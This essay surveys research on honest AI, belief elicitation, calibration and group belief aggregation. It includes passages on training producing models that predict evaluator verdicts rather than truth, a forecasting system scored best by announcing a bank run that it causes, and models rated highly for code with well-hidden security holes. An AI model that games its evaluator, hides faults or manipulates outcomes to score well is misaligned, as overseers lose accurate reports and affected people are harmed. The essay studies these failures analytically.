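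Training may produce an evaluation simulator, which says what the evaluator will say, instead of an honest model that says what is true. If both goals lead to the same best answers throughout training, a method that could produce any top-scoring model could produce one with either goal.

The result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest model this way, but not how likely they are to fail. A method that produced honest models 99% of the time would still fall under the theorem. The proof also depends heavily on the condition of indifference, because if training could produce any top-scoring model, finding a dishonest one is enough to prove the result. Real training methods may favour some models over others, such as those with simpler internal workings. But nobody knows whether honesty is simpler for a model than predicting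 its evaluator, so this isn't very reassuring.

Friedl and colleagues consider plain answers rather than probabilities, but asking for probabilities wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose developers train a model to state the chance that a piece of code works, using a quadratic penalty based on an engineer's label. An honest model and one that reports the chance of a "works" label would receive the same penalties throughout training. After training, if the code had a subtle fault that the engineer would probably miss, the honest model might say 5% and the other 95%.

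### What the theorem leaves open

Developers could improve the evaluator, for example by providing better tools. Astronomers had only inferred Neptune's existence until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, and better tools could likewise let an engineer check code that is now too difficult to check. Each improvement removes some of the cases in which honest models and simulators differ. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

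The theorem concerns feedback on a model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, which is to base some of the feedback on the model's internal workings, using interpretability methods to examine them. If researchers could tell that a model represents the code as broken while it says "works", they could penalise the mismatch. They would need a reliable way to read beliefs, though, and the probes that failed on simple negated sentences show how easily a method can detect something other than belief. Training against an unreliable probe might also teach a model to fool it.

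Developers could also look for a training method that specifically favours honesty. Requiring high capability isn't enough, because an evaluation simulator can be just as capable as an honest model. Building a system that answers questions and pursues no goals in the world doesn't avoid the problem either, since Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to such systems.

Finally, developers could accept inconclusive evidence of honesty. They could train a model on easy questions, test it on hard ones whose answers they know but withhold from the evaluator, and see whether its answers match the truth or the evaluator's mistakes. Good results would be evidence that the model is honest in similar cases, but weaker evidence that it is honest on questions too hard for anyone to check.

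### Predictions that change the outcome

Training can also fail to reward honesty when a prediction affects the event it is about, even if the evaluator is perfect. Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that predictions have no such effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that when this assumption fails, a proper rule can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

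Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. If the system reports a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

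If the newspaper prints a forecast of 30%, the actual probability becomes about 25%, so the forecast is wrong. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% match the probability that results from printing them. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and treat them as the honest forecasts, because they match what the system believes after making them.

The quadratic penalty doesn't lead the system to any of them.

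| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance after the report | Expected quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system gets the lowest penalty by announcing that a run on the bank is certain. The announcement is slightly inaccurate, but it causes a panic that makes the outcome easier to predict, and the penalty is lower when the outcome is less uncertain. This doesn't require a preference for the bank to fail. The system would do the same for any bank whose customers reacted this way.

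Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, not just the quadratic one, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring report almost never matches the resulting probability, except possibly when the report gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

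The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic rule, suppose that changing the report by 10 percentage points changes the actual probability by at most 2. The best-scoring report can then be wrong by up to 10 points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and random patterns of influence, the average distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.10. (This is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.)

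For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as we like if we know a limit on the forecaster's influence. But the rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half, and they prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance. The system would also still have an incentive to favor some honest forecasts over others, since either the highest or the lowest would earn it the most. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

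Changing how the system learns works better than changing the scoring rule. The system can treat people's reaction to its last forecast as fixed and choose the next forecast to match, instead of choosing the forecast that will score best after people react to it. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast that this process no longer changes must be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some common training methods behave this way under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets come close when each trader is small. Other researchers have proposed asking a system what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

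In the bank example, a system that starts by reporting a 30% chance of failure would next report about 25%, then 20%, and eventually settle at 10%. If it started at 70%, it would climb to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, and the system has no incentive to cause a panic, but in the second case the bank will probably fail because the first forecast was high.

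## Does knowing people's beliefs and confidence help an AI system serve them?

If an engineer misses faults in code, a model trained on her verdicts can learn to predict those verdicts instead of whether the code is correct. The same mistakes can lead a system to wrong conclusions about what she wants.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it was holding the ball and approved. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but their approval rewarded failed attempts.

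### A hidden fault with a high rating

Suppose the engineer gives code 5 points if it works and subtracts 20 if she sees a security hole. A model submits three working programs.

| Program | Security hole | What the engineer believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No hole | 5 |
| B | Well hidden | No hole | 5 |
| C | Obvious | There is a hole | −15 |

Suppose a system knows which programs have holes and assumes that the engineer knows too. It would infer from program B that a hole takes off no points, and from program C that it takes off 20. The estimate that best fits both is 10, half the true figure. If the engineer missed nine holes for every one she noticed, the estimate would be only 2. Working code with a hole would then seem to be worth 3 points, so a model trained on this estimate would deliver it rather than nothing.

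A system given the engineer's beliefs would treat B's rating as a rating of code without a hole. It would then use only A and C to estimate how much a hole lowers the engineer's rating, and would get the right answer, 20.

### From beliefs to values

Lang and Forré turn this idea into a general method. They describe anything an AI system does as a list of features, each present to some degree. The evaluator likes or dislikes each feature by a fixed amount, R. Then

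value of what happened = Σ (actual strength of each feature) × R,

rating = Σ (strength the evaluator believes each feature has) × R.

A system that knows the ratings and the believed strengths can solve the second equation for R. It can then use the first equation to calculate the value of what actually happened.

One of their examples is a system that writes stories for a particular child. The numbers show how strongly the child perceives each feature.

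| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply that a non-linear plot is worth 2 and a moral lesson −1. Story 3 then implies that scariness is worth 1, and story 1 that rule-breaking is worth −2. These four ratings are enough for the system to infer that it should write scary stories with non-linear plots and no moral lessons.

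Ambiguity remains when different values would produce the same ratings but assign different scores to something the AI system could do. If the engineer had rated only programs A and B, her ratings would be the same whether a hole was worth −20 or +20 to her. Adding program C removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the hole in B. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour can be built by scaling and adding the features that the evaluator perceived in the examples she rated.

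The evaluator needs to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes, though she doesn't have to understand everything she sees. If she never notices one kind, the system can't learn from her ratings how much she would mind it, however well it models her beliefs.

Knowing something about an evaluator's values in advance can resolve some of the ambiguity in her feedback. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator watches from below as a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button in one square. She can't tell whether the hand is on the button or in the other square of the same column, so if she approves of a press, she could want either. But suppose the system knows that she doesn't care how the scene is oriented. Then she values a hand above the button no more than a hand beside it, and she can see when the hand is beside it. If she doesn't approve of presses beside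 the button, she must be approving of presses on the button itself.

### Where would a model of her beliefs come from?

A model of an evaluator's beliefs can't come from her ratings alone, because behaviour without further assumptions doesn't separate a person's goals from their errors. Lang and Forré also point out that a belief model can be correct but useless. If its only feature is "goodness", anyone who could specify the strength of that feature in each case would already know her values. Modelling her beliefs helps only if they are easier to find out than her values.

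The system could sometimes ask people for their beliefs. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a hole in a working program at 25% and rates the program 0. If her rating is an expected value, then 5 − 0.25 × (penalty for a hole) = 0, so a hole lowers the rating by 20 points. This is the same kind of inference as working out a doctor's priorities from her treatment threshold. But no one could report a belief about every feature of a long program, or even list all the features that matter to them.

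Lang and Forré therefore prove that the system doesn't need her exact list. A larger set of features will do, provided that a linear formula can translate it into hers and reproduce her beliefs as well as the facts. They suggest using the internal activations of a capable AI model, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in them. The procedure would be:

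1. Show a model what the evaluator saw, and get it to represent this as she understood it.
2. Train a linear probe to predict her ratings from those activations.
3. Apply the same probe to the activations of the full-strength model when it looks at what really happened.

Lang and Forré consider part of the first step the most speculative in their proposal. If the evaluator's only problem is a bad camera angle, developers could show the model the same video. If she lacks expertise, they could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version saved earlier in training. But the instruction might change only what the model writes. If its activations still represented the hole the engineer missed, the probe would again learn that holes are harmless. The paper is theoretical and includes no test of the proposal.

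An earlier version of the idea concerned false beliefs about what a system can do, rather than what it has done. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) imagine a user who asks a household robot for tea. The quickest plan uses poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. The user suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good leaves from the top, not knowing that the robot can't climb ladders.

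The suggestion is still useful if the robot works out what the user thinks it would achieve, which is tea made with good leaves and a ladder by the cupboard. The robot can then ask which of these matters and find its own way to get the good leaves. Asking "Is tea all you want?" probably wouldn't help, because the user may never have considered that the robot would choose bad leaves.

### Raters who say how sure they are

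Developers usually collect much simpler feedback. They show a rater two answers and record which one she prefers. A reward model gives each answer a score, and training reduces the loss

−log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Here d is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, and σ(d) is the predicted probability that the rater would choose the preferred answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies a similar loss to the language model, without a separate reward model.

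This loss always falls as d grows, so training pushes the scores apart even if the rater was almost undecided. The formula can include her confidence in several ways.

- *As a soft label.* If she is 80% sure, the loss becomes −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d). It is lowest when σ(d) = 0.8, which means a gap of about 1.4, so training no longer rewards a larger one. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) describes this option for both reward models and DPO, though its own tests used simulated raters.
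- *As a margin.* The loss becomes −log σ(d − m), with a larger m for a stronger preference. If she gives the answers 5 and 2 out of 5, m might be 3. A gap of 3 then leaves a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05, so training keeps widening it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds margins to DPO, by default in equal steps from weak to strong preferences.
- *As a weight.* Training multiplies the loss by a smaller number for doubtful comparisons, so they have less influence.

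A soft label records how sure the rater is that one answer is better, and a margin records how much better she thinks it is. The two aren't interchangeable because she can be very sure that one answer is better but think the difference is small, as with Maya and the nearer flat.

### Does the extra information help?

So far, what raters say about the strength of their preferences has helped only a little. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared pairs of answers from language models and marked each preference as "slight" or "clear". Four people judged each pair. They trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to a rater's clear preferences than to the same rater's slight ones. That way, it doesn't matter if one person says "clear" more readily than another.

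Using raters' stated strength of preference in training raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using agreement among the four raters as the measure of strength raised it by 3.0 points. This difference may not mean that raters misjudge the strength of their preferences, because agreement draws on four people's judgments and a stated strength on only one person's. The stated labels were also unbalanced, which limited how many useful comparisons they provided. How long raters took to answer, another possible sign of strength, didn't help.

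MultiPref's raters also reported how confident they were. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) reports that about 69% of the answers were "absolutely confident". Filtering out low-confidence judgments removed only 1,712 of 41,844 (about 4%), so it could hardly have made much difference.

Huang and colleagues consider stated confidence noisy and use agreement between raters instead. Their method estimates each rater's reliability from how that person's votes relate to everyone else's, then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With equally reliable raters and the method's scaling constant set to 1, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51. They report better results than standard training, but the method assumes that the votes reflect a single true preference. It will therefore rate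 someone with unusual tastes as unreliable and give that person less influence on training.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further by allowing that a vote may favor the wrong answer. It gives each vote a reliability w. A vote with w = 1 counts normally, one with w = 0.5 has no effect on training, and one below 0.5 counts for the other answer. The method relies on most votes being sound and identifies the minority that are inconsistent with the rest. It could help with careless clicks, but it may miss the errors of an evaluator who always overlooks the same kind of fault, because those votes are consistent with each other.

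Confidence is useful for training only if people are more often right when they are sure. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the correlation between experts' confidence and whether their ratings were correct was only 0.06 over 384 ratings, which could be chance. For junior raters it was 0.10 over 2,530 ratings, which is too large to be chance but still very weak. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) asked annotators how well they knew a political party's position. Their agreement with a reference set of answers was 0.61 when they said they were fairly sure and 0.34 when they said they could only guess, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may be better at telling whether they know a party's policy than whether their judgment of quality is sound.

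Developers of the largest models have had little success with preference strength either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that Meta used a margin when training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. Most developers still reduce ratings to "chosen" and "rejected".

A small AI model's confidence may be more useful than a person's. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that training on the 30% of labels a weak model was most confident about gave a score of 70.0, compared with 65.7 for human labels. The weak model's confidence comes from the gap between the scores it computes, so it can vary more finely than a choice among a few options on a form.

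### Showing the AI's confidence to a person

AI systems can also report their confidence to people, as when a doctor sees a system's estimate of how likely a patient is to be ill. Developers usually try to calibrate such estimates, but studies have found that people struggle to judge when to trust them. One study found that people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated estimates.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offer an explanation. The doctor has her own view before she sees the AI's number. If she is sensible, she will be more willing to treat when either her own confidence or the AI's is higher. This works if patients are at least as likely to be ill when one number is higher and the other is no lower. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this condition human alignment, and calibration doesn't guarantee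 it.

The proof uses a pattern like the one below. The invented numbers in the cells show how many patients are actually ill in each of six equally common situations.

| Doctor's own confidence | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% ill | – | – |
| Medium | 20% ill | 80% ill | – |
| High | 80% ill | 20% ill | 80% ill |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, so half of the patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of illness are ill. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since the share of patients who are ill rises with it, from 20% to 50% to 60%. But among the patients to whom the AI gives 50%, those she is fairly unsure about are usually ill, and those she is confident about usually aren't.

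Suppose both kinds of error are equally bad. The best policy is then to treat in the three situations where 80% are ill, which gives the right decision 80% of the time. To follow it, the doctor would have to treat at medium confidence but not at high confidence when the AI's estimate is 50%. If she never lets higher confidence count against treatment, she decides correctly at most 70% of the time.

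The result is about a doctor who relies on a reasonable rule because she doesn't have this table, as is usually the case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe her as rational, but a rational doctor who had seen the table would follow it.

Their remedy is multicalibration, which here means making the AI's estimates accurate separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. She would state her confidence first. If her confidence was high, an estimate that would otherwise have been 50% would now be 20%. They prove that this produces human alignment, and that with perfect alignment some sensible rule is also the best possible one. With imperfect alignment, she need lose at most an amount proportional to the size of the violations by following a sensible rule.

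The researchers tested the idea on 15,063 predictions by 471 people across four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes from census data. People's confidence rose with the AI's, as the theory assumes. The AI's advice improved their judgments on every task, but people with its help outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was best. Because the four tasks differ in many other ways, these results can't show that alignment was the reason.

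### An experiment with cards

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then varied the alignment themselves in an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a computer picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card and said how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their answers. They received £0.12 for each point they had at the end.

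Three groups of about 100 people used the same perfectly calibrated AI. Each number the AI gave covered two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the number implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The groups differed in how a computer chose the 21 cards they saw. In the poorly aligned group, the computer favoured black cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's number implied, and red cards when it had fewer, so people's own confidence tended to be low when it should have been high. In the second group, the computer did the opposite, and in the third it chose cards without bias.

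A fourth group saw cards chosen as in the poorly aligned group, but with an AI that had been multicalibrated using data from the other 302 participants. The largest violation of alignment was 20 percentage points in the poorly aligned group, 10 and 6 in the two better-aligned groups, and 12 in the multicalibration group.

The main measure was how often people's final guess was the pile's more common colour. When people's first guess was wrong, the two better-aligned groups ended up choosing the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than the poorly aligned group. The evidence for a difference was very strong, with odds of over 100 to 1.

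Multicalibration improved the result by only about 2 points, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess was right, but weak (2.6 to 1) when it was wrong.

The smaller figure better indicates what a developer could achieve, because the multicalibration comparison changes only the AI and keeps the choice of cards the same. The three original groups saw differently chosen cards, so they differed both in how misleading their own evidence was and in how well the AI's confidence fitted theirs. Comparing only rounds with the same kind of first guess reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from finer adjustments or more data, since their procedure removed less than half of the largest violation.

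### Learning when to rely on the AI

A doctor who uses the same system for years could learn from experience when to trust it. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) asked how much alignment would speed up this learning. They measured regret, the total value the doctor loses over T decisions because she doesn't yet know the best policy.

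If she has H levels of confidence and the AI has B, there are H × B combinations to learn about. Without alignment, any method of learning will in some cases have a regret that grows at least in proportion to

√(H × B × T).

With perfect alignment, she needs only one cutoff for each level of her own confidence, such as "when I'm fairly unsure, treat if the AI says more than 60%". Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a method whose regret grows no faster than in proportion to

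√(H × T × log T).

The formula no longer contains B. If she has four levels and the AI has ten, she has to learn four cutoffs instead of 40 separate rules. If H is small enough compared with T, H drops out of the formula too.

The researchers tested the method on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Although alignment was imperfect, methods that looked for cutoffs lost less than one that treated every combination of human and AI confidence separately, except on the census task. Cutoffs require only a weaker condition than alignment. In the doctor's case, illness must become more common as the AI's confidence rises while the doctor's stays the same. The census data often violated the equivalent condition.

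These tests used algorithms working through recorded decisions, so they don't show that people would learn faster. The theory also assumes that the doctor always finds out whether she was right. This is realistic when she starts antibiotics while waiting for a laboratory result that will arrive anyway, but less so when the only way to learn whether a treatment would have worked is to give it.

Multicalibration also requires the doctor to report her confidence accurately before she sees the AI's. If she says "high" whenever she wants the record to support treatment, the AI will fit its own confidence to a level of confidence she doesn't have.

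## Can sharing probabilities bring a group into agreement?

A doctor who consults an AI system makes the final decision herself, but a council or safety committee has to combine the views of several people, who may differ in both their goals and their beliefs. A theorem supports the hope that they will agree once they share their probabilities, but it applies only to their credences, not their goals, and only if they reason in a particular way.

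### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people can't "agree to disagree" if they start from the same prior (their credences before seeing any evidence), update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current credences. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Their credences must then be equal, even if they have different evidence and never describe it.

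Suppose the café owner and the father both start at 50% that the council will build the road. Each then gets a private hint from a different councillor, and both know that such hints are independent and right 80% of the time. She hears "yes" and raises her probability to 80%, while he hears "no" and lowers his to 20%. When they tell each other their probabilities, each can work out what the other heard. The hints cancel out, and both return to 50%.

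If both had heard "yes", both would have said 80%, and the exchange would have raised their probabilities to 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%, so two people who give the same number may still learn a lot from each other.

Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson as saying that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know. It can also be a poor summary. Suppose two people each see a different coin land, and they are asked whether the coins match. Each says 50%, so neither learns anything from the other's answer. They agree, but they would have known the answer if they had told each other how their coins landed.

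Real groups rarely meet Aumann's conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. The father may suspect the café owner of exaggerating the case for the road because she wants it, and then he can't infer her evidence from the probability she gives. The proof also requires each of them to know that the other updates by Bayes' rule and only on true information.

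People with different background assumptions can disagree more after seeing the same evidence, even if they all follow Bayes' rule. Suppose both neighbours are 50% sure that the road would be noisy, and the council publishes a report saying it would be quiet. The café owner thinks such a report is three times as likely if the road would be quiet, so she drops to 25%. The father thinks the council mostly commissions reassuring reports when it has something to hide. He considers the report twice as likely if the road would be noisy, so he rises to 67%.

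Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, argue that persuasion in such cases depends on first agreeing about the assumptions that determine how much the evidence counts. In 3,051 debates from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, changes of view were more common in debates with concessions and empathy, and less common in those with direct challenges. This is only a correlation, and people may be gentler with an opponent who is already wavering.

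### Combining probabilities that still differ

A group that can't agree on a probability can still produce a single estimate. Suppose one inspector puts the chance that a dam will fail this year at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%.

*Linear pooling* takes the ordinary average of the inspectors' probabilities, which is 5.05%. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of their odds. Their odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 999 combine to about 1 to 95, or 1.04%, which is roughly a fifth of the linear result.

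Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling because it gives the same answer whether people update before or after they pool. Suppose the inspectors find a crack that is ten times as likely in a dam that is about to fail as in one that isn't. Logarithmic pooling gives 9.5% in either order, whereas linear pooling gives 27% if they update first and 35% if they pool first. But logarithmic pooling also gives each inspector a veto, because if one says 0%, the pooled answer is 0% whatever the other says.

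The computer scientist Eric Neyman has connected the choice of pooling method to the scoring rules used to pay forecasters. Linear pooling corresponds to the quadratic rule, and logarithmic pooling to the logarithmic rule.

| | Penalty if the dam fails | Penalty if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule, average of the two inspectors | 0.9040 | 0.0050 |
| Quadratic rule, pooled forecast of 5.05% | 0.9016 | 0.0026 |
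| Logarithmic rule, average of the two inspectors | 4.605 | 0.053 |
| Logarithmic rule, pooled forecast of 1.04% | 4.562 | 0.010 |

Under each rule, the matching pool's penalty is lower than the inspectors' average penalty by the same amount whether or not the dam fails. Any other forecast would do worse in one of the two cases, so none can guarantee a bigger improvement. The pairing makes sense because only the logarithmic rule treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts.

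The table also shows how payments can make people appear to agree when they don't. If the inspectors are paid under the quadratic rule, they can both report 5.05% and split the money. This lowers their total penalty whatever happens to the dam, and their employer sees two identical forecasts even though the inspectors' actual probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred. Neyman has designed payments that prevent this kind of collusion.

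Neither formula accounts for where the numbers came from. If both neighbours say 80%, both formulas give 80%. That is right if the neighbours spoke to the same councillor, but if they spoke to different ones, the answer should be 94%.

### When people want the same thing for opposite reasons

Once a group has a credence, it still has to decide what to do, and people who share a credence may want opposite things. An obvious procedure is to combine everyone's credences, separately combine everyone's utilities, and choose the act with the highest expected utility.

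In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that no reasonable version of this procedure always works. They required the group's credences to depend only on its members' credences, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. The group had to adopt its members' credences if they were all the same, and it could never choose one act when everyone preferred another. The only procedures that meet these requirements, whatever the members believe and want, take the group's credences from a single person.

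For example, suppose the council proposes a one-way system for the neighbours' street. The café owner wants more traffic and is 90% sure the scheme would bring it, while the father wants less traffic and is 90% sure the scheme would reduce it. Leaving the street alone is worth 0 to both.

| | Credence in more traffic | Value if traffic rises | Value if traffic falls | Expected value of the scheme |
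|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café owner | 0.9 | 8 | −12 | 6 |
| Father | 0.1 | −12 | 8 | 6 |
| Averages used by the group | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both neighbours want the scheme, but the procedure rejects it. Logarithmic pooling wouldn't change this, because it also gives a credence of 0.5. Using just one neighbour's credence wouldn't help here either, because the average value is −2 whatever happens to the traffic.

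The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of consensus spurious unanimity. The neighbours back the same act only because their opposed beliefs and opposed values cancel out. Mongin thought such a consensus should carry much less weight with a group than one in which people agree for the same reasons, and he seems right. The usual argument for respecting unanimity is that nobody would be worse off by their own standards, but here one of the neighbours certainly will be.

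Sharing information would reduce support for the scheme. The café owner supports it only if her credence that traffic will increase is above 0.6, and the father only if his is below 0.4. If they settle on the same number, at least one of them will withdraw support. So agreeing on a probability can end a consensus about what to do as well as create one.

In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed requiring a group to follow a unanimous preference only where its members agree on the relevant probabilities. Under this weaker requirement, averaging credences and utilities separately becomes acceptable. The drawback is that the council has to tell two residents who both want the scheme that their agreement rests on conflicting probabilities, and it needs to know their credences to do that.

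### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson has proposed a form of government, called futarchy, that deliberately separates questions of value from questions of fact. Its slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters choose representatives, who define a numerical measure of how well the society is doing. Speculators then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure.

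Each proposal gets two markets. Traders in one predict the measure if the policy goes ahead, and traders in the other predict it if the policy doesn't. The government adopts the policy if the first market's price is clearly higher. The organisers then cancel all trades in the market whose condition wasn't met and return the money.

Futarchy aggregates beliefs and values separately, using a market for beliefs and an election for values, so Hylland and Zeckhauser's result applies. A futarchy that gave the neighbours equal weight and settled on a 50% chance of more traffic would reject the one-way system, even though they agreed on it. That isn't much of an objection to futarchy, because their agreement was so spurious.

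A better objection is that the two prices may differ for reasons unrelated to the policy's effects. Suppose the measure will be 70 if the town's finances turn out healthy and 50 if they don't, and the one-way system would lower it by 5 in either case. Traders expect the council to learn the state of the finances before deciding, and to adopt the system only if the finances are healthy. The price will then be 65 in the "if adopted" market and 50 in the other, so a system that would lower the measure by 5 looks 15 points better than doing nothing.

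The bias shrinks if the town acts on the prices immediately, before anyone can learn anything new. The town could remove the bias by deciding some proposals at random and settling only the bets on those, but it would then sometimes have to adopt a policy it had good reason to think was bad.

The measure is another weak point, because anything the representatives leave out of it isn't counted. Developers face the same difficulty when they write a reward function. Voting on values also doesn't bring people's values any closer together, since the minority is outvoted rather than persuaded.

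Market prices are also a biased measure of a group's beliefs. People with more money move them further, and people with a stake in the outcome may bet as insurance, like Ines with her drought. A market also can't pay out after human extinction, so it gives traders no reason to bet honestly on that outcome.

### Agreement about every proposition

A more ambitious idea, discussed informally, is to define alignment as people, and eventually AI systems, having the same degree of confidence in every proposition.

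Krantz, a small project whose creator has sought funding on the grants site Manifund, would keep a public ledger where people record how confident they are in various claims and how important they think each one is. It would direct each user to the most "cruxy" claim they hadn't yet considered, meaning the one most likely to change their other views. People would earn money when their entries led others to such claims.

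Directing people to their cruxes is a sensible aim, but a completed ledger wouldn't settle the dispute over the road. The café owner and the father could agree on every fact, including what each of them wants, and still want different things.

The ledger could include claims about value, such as "the road would be good for the town". Agreement on those claims would be more valuable. But as with Maya's two possible moves, people who are all 90% sure that the road would be good could still disagree about whether it was worth the money.

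Such a ledger could help people bargain, because each would know what the others cared about. It also depends on the empirical assumption that people who find their cruxes and discuss them will converge.

### A tournament in persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested this assumption in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chances of various global disasters, discussed them in teams, and could earn money for arguments that persuaded others.

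The groups ended far apart, especially on AI.

| Median estimate for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Several participants blamed the format. In the discussion below the announcement, one said that comment threads were inadequate for such complicated topics and wished for calls instead. Another, whose team-mates were a dozen mostly anonymous users, often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time it came. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

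Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster unusually worried about AI, who thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a mystery how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect, which made the problem start to look solvable. But the same person probably had other doubts of that kind that the two of them never discussed.

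*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation. The result would be puzzling if the participants had been reasoning as Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

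Some of the gap may come from the answer format rather than from different beliefs. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the Institute thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

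Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* gives a rare example of someone changing his estimate because of other people's numbers. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, still several times the experts' figure. Someone who met Aumann's conditions would have had to end up in agreement with the experts, but Alexander had read some of the arguments behind the lower numbers and found them weak.

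### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

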